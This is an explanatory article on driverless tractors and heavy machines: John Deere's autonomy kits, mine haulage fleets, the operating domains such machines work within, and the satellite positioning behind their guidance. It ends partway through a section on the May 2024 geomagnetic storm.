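# Driverless tractors and heavy machines: John Deere and autonomy off the public road

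## How farm and heavy machines came to run without a driver

A driverless, or autonomous, machine works with nobody aboard and nobody continuously steering it from elsewhere. Driverless trucks have carried ore around mines since 2008, and some farmers in the American Midwest now leave a large tractor tilling the soil while they sleep. These machines run on private land, where the owner can partly control who comes near them. The best-known farm version comes from John Deere (formally Deere & Company), an American manufacturer that began with a steel plow nearly two centuries ago and now makes tractors, harvesters, construction machines and mowers. Deere sells it as a kit of cameras, computers and receivers that farmers can add to a tractor they already own.

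A tractor supplies pull, hydraulic pressure and a turning shaft, and the implement, the tool it pulls or carries, works the soil or the crop. After a corn harvest, for example, stalks cover the ground and heavy wheels have packed the soil. A farmer may pull a ripper, whose long shanks break up the packed layer, or a disk, which chops the stalks and mixes them in. In spring a field cultivator loosens and levels the top few inches so that the planter can follow. Farmers call this work tillage, and it is monotonous. The driver lowers the tool at one edge of the field, drives to the far edge, lifts it, turns, lines up beside the last pass and lowers it again. In AgWeb's *Faster Tillage, Smarter Spraying*, Michael Porter, who markets tillage equipment for Deere, described an operator who sits in the machine for 12 hours a day and perhaps finishes one or two fields. The driver also watches the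 whole time for a plugged tool, a wet hole or anyone who has walked into the field.

### Three things people call autonomy

Manufacturers have automated the driver's job piece by piece, and people use the word "autonomy" for very different amounts of it.

Steering was the first task to be automated. With automatic guidance, or autosteer, a receiver works out the tractor's position from navigation satellites and a controller turns the wheels to hold a planned line. The driver stays in the cab to mind the implement and keep a lookout. Deere calls its version AutoTrac, and an add-on now also turns the tractor at the end of each row.

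Other products automate a single function. Deere's See & Spray uses cameras on a sprayer's boom to find weeds, and the sprayer then opens only the nozzles it needs. According to Deere figures reported by AgWeb, it covered more than 5 million US acres in a year and cut the use of non-residual herbicide by nearly half. Combines, the machines that harvest grain, have similar features. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), Deere combine specialist Tim Ford described one that sets the driving speed from forward-looking cameras and satellite views of the crop, and another that keeps grain loss within limits the farmer sets. When John Deere (2026) announced its next combines in February, it promised to minimize how often the operator has to intervene, which means the machines still need an operator.

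Hands-free baling automates much of the operator's work but keeps a person in the seat. *John Deere goes hands-free with automatic baling capability* (Daily, 2026) describes a tractor and round baler that follow the windrow (the line of cut hay), weave from side to side so that the bale fills evenly, control their own speed, operate the baler's gate and turn at the end of the field. In Deere's tests, bales per hour rose by 8.4%, tons baled per gallon of fuel rose by 4.4%, and the operator's steering and control inputs fell by up to 76%. The last figure counts only hand movements, so it doesn't show how close the baler is to running without a driver. Even if those inputs fell by 100%, the baler could still need somebody aboard to notice a child or a dog behind the machine.

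In driverless operation, the machine also takes over the job of keeping watch. As Porter described it in AgriNews, the farmer drives into a field that somebody has already mapped, chooses how to till it, adjusts the tool, climbs down and leaves. The guidance and path-planning software had been on farms for years. "Now we're adding 16 cameras," Porter said. "That replaces the operator in the cab." This slightly overstates what the cameras do, because the farmer still gets alerts and live pictures on a phone and sometimes has to go back to the field, for instance when the tractor has stopped for a person. People remain responsible for the machine and have to be reachable.

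### Deere's route to a tractor with an empty cab

Deere brought satellite guidance to its tractors around 2000, but for most of the next two decades they still had a driver in the cab. According to *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (Happich, Grever and Schöning, 2025), start-ups, smaller firms and research projects presented nearly all the driverless farm machines for more than ten years. The big manufacturers occasionally showed an exploratory project but otherwise held back. The paper dates their change of strategy to roughly the two years before it was written.

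Deere moved somewhat earlier, partly by buying start-ups. In September 2017 it agreed to pay $305 million for Blue River Technology, a Californian company that had developed cameras that could tell crops from weeds. In August 2021 it paid $250 million for Bear Flag Robotics, another Californian firm, which had been fitting existing tractors with self-driving equipment. The two purchases fit the later product fairly well, since Deere needed machine vision good enough to replace a driver's eyes and a way of adding it to tractors that farmers already had. Blue River's staff still help with daily operation by looking at pictures from tractors that have stopped in front of something.

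Deere showed its first driverless tractor, an 8R pulling a chisel plow, in January 2022 at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas. Trials with customers had begun about two years earlier. In the year the 8R began shipping for tillage, Precision Farming Dealer reported that Deere intended to have a complete driverless system for corn and soybeans by 2030, covering spring tillage, planting, spraying, harvest and fall tillage.

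John Deere showed the second generation at the same fair three years later. On January 6, 2025, the company's *Autonomy will support Deere customers across agriculture, construction, and commercial landscaping* (2025) presented four machines: a 9RX tractor for large fields, a 5ML tractor for spraying orchards, a dump truck for quarries and a battery-electric mower for landscaping firms. The 9RX had 16 cameras that gave a 360-degree view. The new kit also judged depth more accurately at long range, which let the tractor go faster and pull wider tools.

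Of the four, only the field tractor became a product. John Deere (2025) released the tillage kit on February 27, 2025. It fits 8R and 8RX tractors from midway through model year 2020 onward and 9R and 9RX tractors from 2022 onward. A second kit adds lights, wiring and a satellite receiver mast to Deere tillage tools built since 2017. Fitting older tractors matters commercially because a large tractor stays on a farm for many years. Willy Pell, who runs Blue River, said in AgWeb's *John Deere Introducing Next Generation Perception Autonomy Kits*, "Farmers should not have to buy a new tractor to experience autonomy." The kit works only with Deere implements.

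Availability was limited after the release. In September 2025, Porter still described the kit as a product for corn and soybean fields in the Midwest. Deere opened general orders on November 3 in every state except Alaska, Hawaii and California.

The most informative account of driverless tillage in the field is *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage* (Kramer, 2026), an interview with Tyler Zima, who manages tillage and autonomy products at RDO Equipment, a dealer in the upper Midwest. In 2024 RDO's customers tried Deere's pilot machines. Zima recalled that uptime was "very low" and that the tractors stopped for many things they should have ignored. In 2025 customers put kits on their own machines, four in the spring and three more in the fall. Over the year these tractors tilled 13,000 acres without a driver, about 20 square miles. On almost half of the roughly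 70 days of fieldwork that fall, RDO saw five or more hours of driverless running, not necessarily in one stretch. On a few days it saw more than 12 hours.

RDO sells the kit, so Zima had good reason to praise it, but the numbers are specific and some are unflattering. Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025) called 2025 the first season in which many farmers could see the technology working "at scale". For RDO, that meant only seven tractors, with five hours counting as a good day.

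During 2026 Deere widened the range of equipment. In January John Deere (2026) offered an "autonomy ready" version of its 2730 combination ripper, two wide field cultivators and a set of smaller high-speed disks, and promised upgrade kits for older rippers from the summer. In February John Deere (2026) announced 8R and 8RX tractors with new horsepower options, also autonomy ready for tillage. Zima told Kramer that an autonomy-ready tractor leaves the factory prepared for the cameras and their processors, but the buyer still has to add them. Many such tractors will spend years with a driver in the cab, so sales of autonomy-ready machines will be a poor measure of how many run without one.

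Zima said Deere hopes to cover its whole tillage line by the end of 2027. That would complete two of the five jobs in the plan for 2030, and they are the two easiest. A missed strip of tillage does little harm compared with a badly planted row, which stays that way all season.

### Mines started earlier and went further

By the time Deere showed its 8R, driverless trucks had been working in mines for fourteen years. Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, put the first commercial fleet into service in 2008 at Gabriela Mistral, a copper mine in Chile. Its American rival Caterpillar followed a few years later. In what the industry calls autonomous haulage, trucks carry ore or waste on the mine's own roads, and a central system assigns their routes and keeps them apart.

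Mine haulage suits a machine better than most work. In *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, Evans points out that haul trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled environment, while drilling, blasting and maintenance are much less predictable. Scale also helps, though Evans does not discuss it. A mine can spread the cost of a control room and a radio network over dozens of trucks that run day and night, whereas a corn farmer has one or two tractors and needs them for tillage during a few weeks in spring and fall.

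In the Pilbara, the iron ore region of Western Australia, more than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks are driverless, and controllers watch them from a building near Perth Airport, over 1,500 km away. All 41 of BHP's Komatsu trucks at its South Flank mine are driverless too. Hancock Iron Ore's Roy Hill mine is the most interesting example of retrofitting. By late 2025 it had converted all 78 of its trucks, a mix of Caterpillar and Hitachi models, to run under one system from the Swedish supplier Epiroc. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reported in November that the converted fleet had moved more than 500 million tonnes of material.

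The research firm GlobalData put the number of these trucks worldwide at about 1,070 in 2022. Evans cites a newer figure from the same firm of more than 3,800 in surface mines by 2025, with the most in China and the second most in Australia. If GlobalData counted the same way both times, the fleet grew to about three and a half times its size in three years.

The number of autonomous mining trucks has probably grown a good deal, mostly in China, since GlobalData counted more than 3,800 worldwide in 2025. In August 2026 the Chinese supplier CiDi reported that it had shipped 1,900 in total (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). In October Edstrom (2026), in *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*, reported that another supplier, Eacon Mining Technology, had passed 1,500 installations on battery-electric trucks alone.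 Together the two companies account for about 3,400 trucks, nearly as many as GlobalData's worldwide count. But both totals are the companies' own, and some of the trucks may be waiting for their mines to open or may already have retired. "More than 3,800" is therefore the safest number to quote, with a note that it describes 2025.

### What farmers and contractors can get at the end of 2026

Haul trucks and Deere's tillage kit are the clearest cases of driverless machines in ordinary commercial use. Many other products are at various stages of development.

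AGCO, the American group that owns Fendt and Massey Ferguson, has a retrofit kit that competes directly with Deere's. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes it as an add-on "digital driver" that takes a map of the field, plans a simple job and carries it out with little human input. Sabanto, a much smaller Iowa company whose business is also retrofits, has been moving beyond tillage. In June 2026 it announced that it had linked its driverless tractors to a Verdant Robotics sprayer that treats individual plants (Sabanto, 2026). In November it added support for a widely used family of planter controls, according to High Plains Journal's *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (2026).

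One farmer has already taken driverless planting further than Deere's own products allow. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) profiles Quint Pottinger, who grows 2,000 acres of row crops in Kentucky. After three years of drought, his lender told him, in effect, to cut costs or get out. He bought a driverless retrofit kit, a smaller tractor and an eight-row planter. On planting days in 2026, he woke the tractor's computer with a text message at about 5:30 in the morning, checked the cameras, started the tractor by 6 and let it plant until around midnight. No company ran the operation for him, and it was not a research trial.

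Deere advertises its new 8R tractors for planters of 24 rows and more, covering up to 1,200 acres in a day. Machines have grown that large partly because each one needs a driver. Pottinger instead used a small planter that works an 18-hour day. This was only one farm in one season, and a driver operated the combine at harvest, but it suggests that driverless farms could use smaller machines working longer hours.

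Driverless tractors for orchards and vineyards are at the pilot stage. Kubota, a Japanese maker best known for smaller tractors, works with the Californian start-up Agtonomy. Martin (2026) reported in October, in *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program*, that the two were extending their pilot to the M5L, a low tractor for orchards and nut groves, which they expect to spray, mow and cultivate. Kubota still describes commercialization as a goal.

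CNH, the group behind Case IH and New Holland, showed a tractor with no cab in 2016 and bought Raven Industries, a specialist in guidance and autonomy, in 2021. In Europe, several firms have chosen to work together, and Happich and colleagues credit two alliances there with much of the recent push toward autonomy. One joins the machinery makers CLAAS and Amazone with the robot builder AgXeed. The other joins Lemken, which makes tillage tools, with Krone, which makes hay and forage machines.

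At its January 2025 presentation, Deere also unveiled an orchard tractor, a mower and a quarry truck, without giving dates for their sale. The orchard tractor carries lidar, which measures distance with laser light, because dense tree canopies sometimes block the satellite signal. According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines*, a grower sprays the same trees six to eight times a season at 2.5 miles an hour. The mower has eight cameras, two on each side. The quarry truck has 12, and its loop between the digging face and the crusher closely resembles mine haulage on a smaller scale.

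In construction, though, Deere's customers are buying technology that helps a driver. In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), John Deere reported that factory orders for SmartGrade, which automatically controls the blade of a bulldozer or grader, had risen by more than 50% since the start of its financial year. Sales of its jobsite safety products were up nearly 40% on the year before. The driverless dump truck shown in Las Vegas was a 460 P-Tier, but the updated version that John Deere (2025) launched for ordinary buyers two months later has an operator in the cab. Its new vision system detects objects around the truck and alerts the operator.

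## Choosing a task and a site the machine can handle alone

Before a tractor can work alone, somebody has to decide which job it will do, on which ground and in what conditions. The machine's operating domain is a written description of the tasks, places and weather in which its makers designed it to run without a driver, and of the people who may be present. Engineers usually call this the operational design domain, or ODD, a term they took from the car industry. A car's ODD mostly describes roads and traffic, but a farm machine's also has to describe the work, because the work keeps changing the ground that the machine drives over.

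### Writing down where the machine may work

Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, offer a detailed method for farming, which they call Ag-ODD. Two of the four work for the German combine maker CLAAS, and harvesting wheat is one of their examples. They begin with a plain description of the job and draft a list of permitted conditions. Then they imagine scenes the machine might meet and check each one against the list. To avoid forgetting something, they build the scenes from seven layers. Six come from PEGASUS, a project on testing automated cars, and the seventh is their own addition. For wheat, the layers would hold things like these:

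1. The field itself: its shape, its surface and the state of the crop.
2. Fixed surroundings, such as a road or a line of trees.
3. Temporary changes, such as a fallen tree at the field's edge.
4. Objects, including the combine, other tractors and a walker with a dog.
5. Weather and light, including fog and a low sun.
6. Digital information, such as the planned route.
7. The process, here the harvest, which turns tall wheat into stubble.

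In the first draft, the combine harvests day and night. Trained people cut the outer strip of the field beforehand so the combine has a clear edge to detect. Other machines may haul grain or sow the next crop in the same field, but people are allowed there only inside a machine. The combine stops for heavy rain or dense fog.

Six imagined scenes show that this is inadequate. One takes place in New Zealand and another in Portugal, and since no certificate covers the whole world, the domain is limited to Portugal. A walker crosses the field with a dog, and spectators gather with umbrellas. Nobody can really prevent this, so the domain is widened to include people, with or without things in their hands. A passing tractor raises dust that blinds sensors much as fog does, so the domain excludes dust that cuts visibility to 50 meters or less. The figure for fog and rain is 25 meters. On a foggy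 morning the grain is too damp to cut, so the domain includes limits on humidity and grain moisture. It also specifies winter wheat, 40 to 60 cm tall before cutting and 5 to 25 cm after, and a minimum distance from other machines.

Several of these limits are still placeholders, such as a slope of no more than *x*, because the example is deliberately simple. A manufacturer would have to replace each one with a number backed by tests.

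Under this method, anything not listed is outside the domain, and every variety of a listed item is inside unless another entry narrows it. "Tractors", for example, means all tractors unless the list limits them to those under 200 kW. A manufacturer that lists "humans" therefore includes all kinds of people, and Felske and colleagues say that tests should then vary people's skin tone, body size, clothing and behavior.

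Their other example, tillage, has a flaw. It excludes people two meters tall or more because the imagined software might mistake one for a tree. This makes the list consistent but doesn't protect a tall man in the field, because he doesn't know about the exclusion and the tractor, by assumption, can't tell that he is there. An exclusion protects people only if the machine can detect the excluded condition or somebody can prevent it.

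### Why Deere began with tillage

Farm jobs differ in how serious a mistake is and how long it can go unnoticed. Based on both factors, a reasonable order from easiest to hardest to automate is tillage, planting, spraying, orchard work and harvest. This order is a judgement, and the middle of it is debatable.

When a tillage tool plugs, it drags stalks and leaves strips of unworked soil. The farmer can see the strips on a phone or from the road the next morning, and a second pass repairs most of the damage, using some fuel and an hour or two. The field has no crop to ruin, and short stubble doesn't hide much.

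Planting involves almost the same driving, but it is the first job on the list where the implement matters much, because each seed has to go in at the right depth and spacing. A row with a blocked seed tube looks fine from the road, so without sensors on the planter, the farmer learns of the blockage a week or two later, when the seedlings fail to come up. Replanting then takes more seed and uses up part of the growing season. In Illinois Extension's *Your Farm and Autonomous Operations* (2025), the agricultural engineer John Reid said that the really interesting part of autonomy is the implement, more than the driving.

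Spraying adds risks from chemicals, wide equipment and speed. Some trailed sprayers are more than 48 meters wide, and Deere's 2027 models can target weeds at up to 16 mph, according to AgWeb. If the wind picks up or the tank holds the wrong product, the spray can damage a neighbor's crop or reach somebody outside the field. The crop damage may take days to show. In an orchard, the machine often handles the same chemicals under branches that block satellite signals, and workers may be standing behind the next tree. Moving at about walking pace helps, but a tree the machine destroys takes years to replace.

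Harvest comes last mainly because the crop can hide a person in front of the machine. Felske and colleagues note that people often name it as the hardest farm process to automate fully for this reason. A combine also pulls in whatever is in front of it. It must unload its grain too, often into a cart that a tractor pulls alongside while both machines keep moving. Purdue University's *Harvesting in sync* (2025) calls this one of the most intricate maneuvers in the field. Sensors can detect spilled grain within minutes, but by then the farmer is already losing a finished crop.

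How tasks rank by risk of injury is less clear. A big tractor can kill a person whatever it is pulling, so tillage can be dangerous to bystanders even though mistakes do little harm to the crop. Its safety advantage is that the field is open and usually empty.

This made tillage a good place for Deere to learn. The company could test its cameras on real farms while most mistakes in the fieldwork wasted only time and fuel. The pilot tractors that kept stopping for no good reason in 2024 finished late, whereas a planter that did the same in a short spring window could have reduced its owner's yield. Deere's engineers also wanted to relieve people of a time-intensive but low-skilled job, according to ASME's *Driverless Tractor for Hands-Off Farming*. A columnist at No-Till Farmer, a magazine for growers who avoid tillage, mocked Deere for pairing its new tractor with decades-old plow technology,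 but called tillage the "easiest in-field activity to automate."

Manufacturers had earlier tried to start with harvest. Around 2011, Deere, Case IH and Kinze all said they were close to selling driverless tractors to pull grain carts, but by 2018 no such product was widely available (The Star, *US startup hopes to bring driverless tractors into the mainstream*, 2018). Kinze's tractor came when the combine driver called it, drove alongside until the cart was full and returned to a waiting area (AgWeb, *Kinze Automation Project Update*). The idea was attractive because farms are shortest of drivers at harvest, but it put the driverless tractor a few meters from an occupied combine. AGCO returned to the idea in 2024, when it showed an autonomous grain cart and a tillage kit at the same event (Miller, *A Look at AGCO's Autonomous Grain Cart*, 2024).

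Driverless operation has spread slowly even in tillage, the easiest job. Michael Porter, Deere's tillage marketer, said in an article on Magzter that dozens of the company's driverless units tilled fields in 2025. That November, Deere's technology chief, Jahmy Hindman, said a wider release was coming but would not be rapid (Reichenberger, 2025, *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress*).

### An operating domain for one field at night

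Suppose a farmer wants to till 160 acres of corn stubble between nine in the evening and six in the morning. The field has a gravel road on one side, a ditch on another, two power poles in the middle, and a track where neighbors walk their dogs. The table gives an operating domain for this field. The limits on slope, visibility and weather come from the tillage example of Felske and colleagues, the rest are illustrative, and none are Deere's settings.

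| Condition | Limit | What the machine can check | What a person must guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Tractor and tool stay inside the mapped edge, with a margin at the road and ditch | Both positions against the map | The map matches the ground today |
| Slope | 10% at most | Its own tilt | Rain has not cut a new gully |
| Dust | Visibility above 50 m | How far the cameras can see | The lenses are clean at the start |
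| Dark | Lights working on tractor and tool | Lamp faults and picture brightness | The lamps are clean and point the right way |
| Power poles | No tilling within 5 m of a pole or its support wires | Distance to each mapped pole | Every pole and wire is on the map |
| Public access | Nobody expected; stop for anyone who appears | People within view of the cameras | Neighbors know, signs are up, and the field is empty at the start |
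| Other machines | None in the field | Vehicles within view of the cameras | Nobody sends or drives one in |
| Weather and soil | No rain, snow or frozen ground | Rain on the lenses, wheel slip | The soil is fit to work |

Deere's system already does some of the checking in the first row. According to Koenig Equipment's *How to Fulfill Autonomy Boundary Requirements*, a guide from a Deere dealer, a driverless boundary has to meet stricter accuracy rules than an ordinary one, and the tractor can't run alone if the boundary fails them. This catches a badly recorded line, but it may miss one that was recorded accurately before the ditch bank collapsed. (The next section covers errors in the position itself.) The tool carries its own satellite receiver because a wide tool can hit a power pole that the tractor has already cleared.

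Public access is the hardest row. Cameras can detect a person who is in view, but they can't make it less likely that somebody will come. The farmer can reduce that likelihood somewhat by talking to the neighbors and checking the track before leaving, but is asleep after that. This domain therefore assumes that somebody may turn up at two in the morning and that the tractor will have to stop, because simply specifying "no people" would repeat the mistake about the tall man.

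### A Kentucky farm plants 2,000 acres

Quint Pottinger, the Kentucky farmer who planted his whole 2026 crop without a driver, did it on difficult ground. Sabanto, which makes his kit, had been testing in Montana on square, open fields, while Pottinger's fields follow creek bottoms. In KET's *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency*, he said that if the kit worked on his farm, "it could probably work anywhere." *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) reports an estimate that fewer than 50 US farmers were planting this way that spring.

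He also changed the farm to suit the machine. The tractor cannot legally travel driverless on public roads, so he gave up some land and kept some he might otherwise have dropped, leaving three blocks that the tractor could mostly cross on private ground. He expected to need the road only three or four times. Within one block, the tractor stops when it finishes a farm, sends him views from its cameras and waits for his approval before crossing into the next farm.

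The tractor is a 135-horsepower Deere with a 20-foot planter. Sabanto's $70,000 kit adds satellite receivers, video cameras and infrared sensors that detect obstacles. A separate monitor on the planter sends readings on seed depth, spacing and soil contact to Pottinger's iPad over a satellite internet link. He tried the kit in the fall of 2025 on 500 acres of wheat, rye and barley, with a seed drill in place of the planter, and then planted corn with it in the spring.

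KET reported that one small tractor planted 840 acres of corn in ten and a half days, or 80 acres a day. AgWeb's *Kentucky Farmer Saves Thousands of Dollars Letting a Robot Run the Planter* gives a rate of about 10 acres an hour, but a 20-foot planter at 3.5 mph can't cover more than about 8.5. At the speeds Pottinger used, 80 acres takes roughly 9 to 12 hours of actual planting, so the 18- or 20-hour days he describes were either his most productive or included a lot of stopping.

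The first serious problem was that the planter couldn't hold seed depth at 3.5 mph, so Pottinger slowed to 2.8, No-Till Farmer reported. One field took an hour and a half longer, which hardly mattered with nobody in the seat. Buried rocks can break the discs that open the soil, so he pressed the planter's rows down with air bags, which give more than hydraulic cylinders. The tractor can't reverse, so people had to fill in the corners. If somebody took over by hand mid-job, they had to drive the tractor back to the exact spot where it had stopped before it could go on alone.

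Pottinger and his small team still laid out the passes, hauled seed and fuel, and checked the planter in the morning, at noon and in the evening, and once more from home at about eleven. At first he checked it every five minutes. Sabanto recommends checking every four hours, ideally when the tractor needs seed or fuel anyway. He had learned in the fall to plan those stops, and he began setting the tractor an acreage limit that matched its seed and fuel.

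His season suggests that planting is closer to tillage in difficulty than Deere's schedule implies, at least when the planter has a monitor that detects errors. The monitor let him correct the depth while the tractor was still in the field, well before seedlings were due. His season is much weaker evidence about safety, because one tractor on one farm would probably hurt nobody in a year even if its obstacle detection were poor.

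### Small robots in vineyards at night

Vineyards, like orchards, would normally be among the harder sites for autonomous machines, but they can be much easier for a small robot with a different job. According to Coryell (2026), in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?*, organic growers can fight vine diseases such as mildew with ultraviolet lamps on autonomous machines instead of spray, although California's workplace code requires human direction. One such machine is Thorvald, from the Norwegian firm Saga Robotics. The robots work at night because mildew uses daylight to repair the damage from the lamps.

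Low weight makes a machine much safer, because the energy in a collision rises with mass and with the square of speed. A tractor and tool of 15 tonnes moving at 2.5 meters a second carry nearly 200 times as much energy as a 500 kg robot moving at one meter a second. The robot could still knock somebody down or pin them against a post, but it is far less likely to kill them. It also sprays no chemical that could drift onto a neighbor, although its lamps can burn eyes and skin at close range. If the robot misses a row, the grower may not know until mildew appears, and by then part of the crop is at risk.

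The rows are also usually empty at night, so the robot meets far fewer people. But growers often pick grapes at night too, and somebody has to make sure the robot and the pickers are never in the same rows.

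## Keeping the machine on its planned path

Keeping a tractor five meters from a power pole requires knowing its position to well under a meter. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several meters, so guidance systems add correction signals, motion sensors and, for driverless work, a second receiver on the tool.

### From satellites to a steering angle

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver on the cab roof measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. The receiver needs distances from three satellites to fix its position, and a fourth satellite to work out the error in its own clock.

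Light covers 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so even a tiny timing error throws off the measured distance to a satellite. The satellites' clocks and orbits are slightly off. The ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas high in the atmosphere, delays the signals by an amount that changes through the day. Some signals bounce off a shed or a tree line and arrive late. All of these errors have a larger effect on the calculated position when the visible satellites sit close together in the sky.

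Most satellite positioning errors are nearly the same for two receivers a few kilometers apart. A base station at a known point can therefore measure the error and radio a correction to the tractor. The most accurate common method, real-time kinematic (RTK), also tracks the satellite's radio wave, which has a wavelength of about 19 cm. Once the receiver has worked out how many whole wavelengths lie between it and each satellite, it can fix its position to within a few centimeters. If the signal is interrupted, the receiver can lose this count and have to work it out again.

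*Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of correction that American farmers can choose from. WAAS, a free service built for aviation, is good enough for mapping and for spreading fertilizer. Deere's StarFire and its competitors send more accurate corrections by satellite, usually for a fee. For planting, farmers often use RTK, from one base station or a network, because later machines have to find the same rows.

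Motion sensors fill the gaps between satellite readings and correct for tilt. On a 10% side slope, an antenna 3.5 m above the ground shifts about 35 cm downhill relative to the wheels. Wheel sensors measure speed but read too high when the wheels slip. Software called a Kalman filter uses these sensors to predict the next position, then averages the prediction with the satellite reading, giving more weight to whichever has been more reliable.

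The same software can guide a tractor through a short loss of satellite signal. In *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor*, a student project at Florida Gulf Coast University, Merryman-Smith, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a 20-second loss, and the estimated position drifted by 2.46 m. The drift could be larger in real mud or smaller with better sensors, but a couple of meters is already too much beside a ditch.

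Planning software uses the field boundary and the tool's width to fill the field with parallel passes that overlap slightly. At each end it leaves a headland, a strip where the tractor turns, and marks where the tool should lift and drop. If the next pass is too close for the tractor's tightest U-turn, the software has the tractor swing wide first or skip a few passes and come back for them. According to John Deere, its kit uses AutoPath to lay out the lines and AutoTrac Turn Automation for the turns.

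The controller recalculates the steering angle many times a second. In pure pursuit, a common method, it picks a point some distance ahead on the planned line and steers along an arc toward it. If the tractor is parallel to the line but off to one side, the curvature of the arc is roughly twice the sideways error divided by the square of the look-ahead distance. For a tractor 10 cm off its line with a look-ahead distance of 5 m, the arc has a radius of 125 m. If the axles are 3 m apart, the front wheels turn by about 1.4 degrees. Reducing the look-ahead distance to 2.5 m makes the correction four times as sharp, which brings the tractor back sooner but can make it weave.

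### Why the tool needs its own receiver

All of this keeps the tractor on its line, but the tool it tows can still be off that line. On a side slope, gravity pulls the tool downhill, and a patch of hard soil under one wing can swing it to one side. If the tool swings two degrees at the hitch, its center, 8 m back, moves 28 cm sideways, but the receiver on the cab shows no error.

A driver would notice the tool drifting downhill by looking back. A driverless tractor relies on a receiver on the tool instead, because, as Porter told AgWeb, "we need to know where this tool is at all times." A guidance system can use the positions of the tractor and the tool to move the tractor slightly uphill, so that the tool stays on its planned path.

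Turns need even more care. If a 64-foot (19.5 m) field cultivator has its wheels 8 m behind the hitch, and the hitch follows a circle of 12 m radius, the cultivator's center cuts the corner and settles onto a circle of about 9 m radius. Its outer wing reaches nearly 19 m from the center of the turn, while the tractor's outer wheels reach only about 14 m.

### How much room to leave beside a ditch

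Suppose the same cultivator works along a ditch and the geofence follows the ditch's edge. The planner has to leave half the tool's width, 9.75 m, between the tool's center line and the geofence, plus a margin for everything that could push the tool outward. The figures below are illustrative.

| Possible error toward the ditch | Normal running | No receiver on the tool | Corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
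| Satellite position | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 2.00 m |
| Recorded boundary | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Tool drift not yet corrected | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 0.20 m |
| Sideways travel while stopping | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Margin needed | 0.65 m | 1.05 m | 2.60 m |

The stopping figure assumes the tractor needs 7.5 m to stop and is pointing about two degrees toward the ditch. During normal operation, the tractor's center line should be at least 10.4 m from the geofence.

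Adding the errors assumes that they all push toward the ditch at once, which is unlikely. If they were independent, an engineer could square them, add the squares and take the square root, which gives 0.38 m. But errors on a slope may well be related, and the extra 27 cm from adding them takes up only about a twentieth of an acre along half a mile of ditch, which is not worth risking the tool to save.

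A wrong setting can easily use up this margin. Deere sells its cultivator in 64- and 69-foot versions. If somebody tows the wider one with the narrower one selected, each wing reaches 76 cm further than the plan allows for.

### How positioning fails

When corrections stop arriving, accuracy usually declines over seconds or minutes, and the receiver's own estimate of its error rises. A well-designed machine compares that estimate with the margin it has left. In the middle of a large field it may be able to continue for a while, but beside the ditch in the example it should stop well before the error reaches two meters. It then needs to alert somebody. (It may also lose its data link to the supervisor, which is a separate failure.)

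Under trees, leaves weaken the signals and branches reflect them, so the position reading may jump before it disappears. The machine can slow down and rely on its motion sensors for a few seconds, but to go further it needs another way to find the row. Merryman-Smith and colleagues cite earlier work on small robots that used lidar to drive under crop canopy. Combining the lidar with motion sensors raised the average distance between human interventions from 51.6 m to 400 m in fields without major gaps.

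Jamming drowns the satellite signals in radio noise. The receiver loses its position, so the fault is fairly obvious and the machine should stop. Spoofing is worse because it supplies false signals that look real. Gov.pl's *When GPS lies* (2026) describes Polish rental scooters that braked abruptly because a false position put them inside a restricted zone. A tractor could instead fail to stop when it should. If spoofing moved its apparent position ten meters into the field, it could drive into the ditch without crossing the geofence on its map.

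Using several satellite systems helps when one has a fault. Agriland's *Finnish farmers and foresters suffer GPS disruption* also recommends this as protection against interference, but Gov.pl notes that interference typically affects all the systems at once. Motion sensors are better at catching a sudden false jump in position, since a tractor can't move ten meters sideways in a second. A slow shift looks more like ordinary drift, so catching it may take cameras or lidar that can recognize a fence or a row of trees.

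A machine can pass every positioning check and still follow a wrong or outdated map, such as one recorded before a ditch bank collapsed. Similarly, if someone moves a base station by a meter without entering its new location, every path shifts by a meter while the receiver still shows centimeter accuracy. Parking the machine over a known marker before each job would reveal that the base station had moved. Detecting a change in the field requires an inspection or sensors that can detect the hazard itself. Mines face a related problem. In one recorded accident, a driverless truck followed a route that nobody had marked on the ground.

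### The storm of May 2024

On May 10, 2024, the strongest geomagnetic storm in about 20 years reached Earth in the middle of corn planting. Scientists later named it the Gannon storm, after space weather researcher Jennifer Gannon. Charged particles from the sun disturbed the ionosphere over the Midwest. The disturbance delayed satellite signals unevenly and made many receivers lose track of them.

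Younas, Nishimura and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of space weather on GPS positions in *Spatio‐temporal evolution of mid‐latitude GPS scintillation and position errors*, using fixed receivers, whose true positions don't change. Errors reached 70 m in the central United States and 10 to 20 m in the Southwest. Large errors occurred even when enough satellites were visible, according to NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*, so counting satellites would not have caught the problem.

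Farmers first reported trouble in North Dakota at about 3 p.m. Central time, and reports from further south followed. Griffin and colleagues estimate that the farm outage lasted roughly four hours that afternoon and evening, with lingering effects over the next two days. The peak at the fixed receivers lasted about six hours, according to *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025), a Space.com article.

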